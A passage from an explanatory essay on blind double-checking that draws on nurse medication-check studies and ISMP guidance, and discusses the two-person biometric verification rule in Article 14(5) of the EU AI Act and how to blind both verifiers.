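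In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) report on a children's hospital where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses and instructed nurses not to share details beforehand. In 92.5 per cent of those 3,563 cases, the first nurse still gave the second nurse information that could influence the check. Only 36, or 1 per cent, were checked independently.

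Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were not significantly lower with one than without (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a useful benefit or with none. The data can't show whether independent checks work, because there were so few independent checks. When nurses double-checked a dose without having to, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower, but those doses may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

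The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, so the hospital was paying for a second person but getting almost no independence. One reason may be that many staff don't value independence. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered it essential and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists several reasons nurses don't follow the rules, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

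Results from simulations are more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) compared single and double checks during the simulated treatment of a patient. According to ISMP, 54 per cent of teams noticed the wrong vial with a single check and 100 per cent with a double check, while 9 per cent noticed a wrong dose with a single check and 33 per cent with a double check. The trial tested the effect of adding a second nurse, so it doesn't show whether keeping her unaware of the first nurse's answer helps.

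ISMP also cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. She caught 15 per cent of these errors with a general checklist and 80 per cent with one that included verifying the patient's identifiers. A blind gatherer's brief should be as specific as the second checklist. ISMP recommends reserving independent checks for a small number of high-risk tasks, because staff with too many checks tend to do them mechanically.

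An AI gatherer doesn't get tired of checking, and software can withhold the proposal more reliably than a busy nurse can. But people can still break the blinding, for example by pasting in the purchasing agent's notes when a blind gatherer gets stuck. The hospital should therefore count how many of its supposedly blind runs stayed blind, as Westbrook and colleagues did with the nurses.

### Two checkers under the EU AI Act

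Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers some uses of biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The article requires separate checks but doesn't require either person to be unaware of an earlier result. Both know that the system has proposed a match, since that is what they have to confirm, and the second person is allowed to know that the first has agreed. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

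An organisation could go further than the law and blind both people. A clerk could shuffle the candidates' photographs and withhold the software's rankings, as Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend for fingerprint searches. The clerk could also keep each person's verdict from the other. This arrangement meets all five conditions unless the police have to act within minutes or the search returns only one face.
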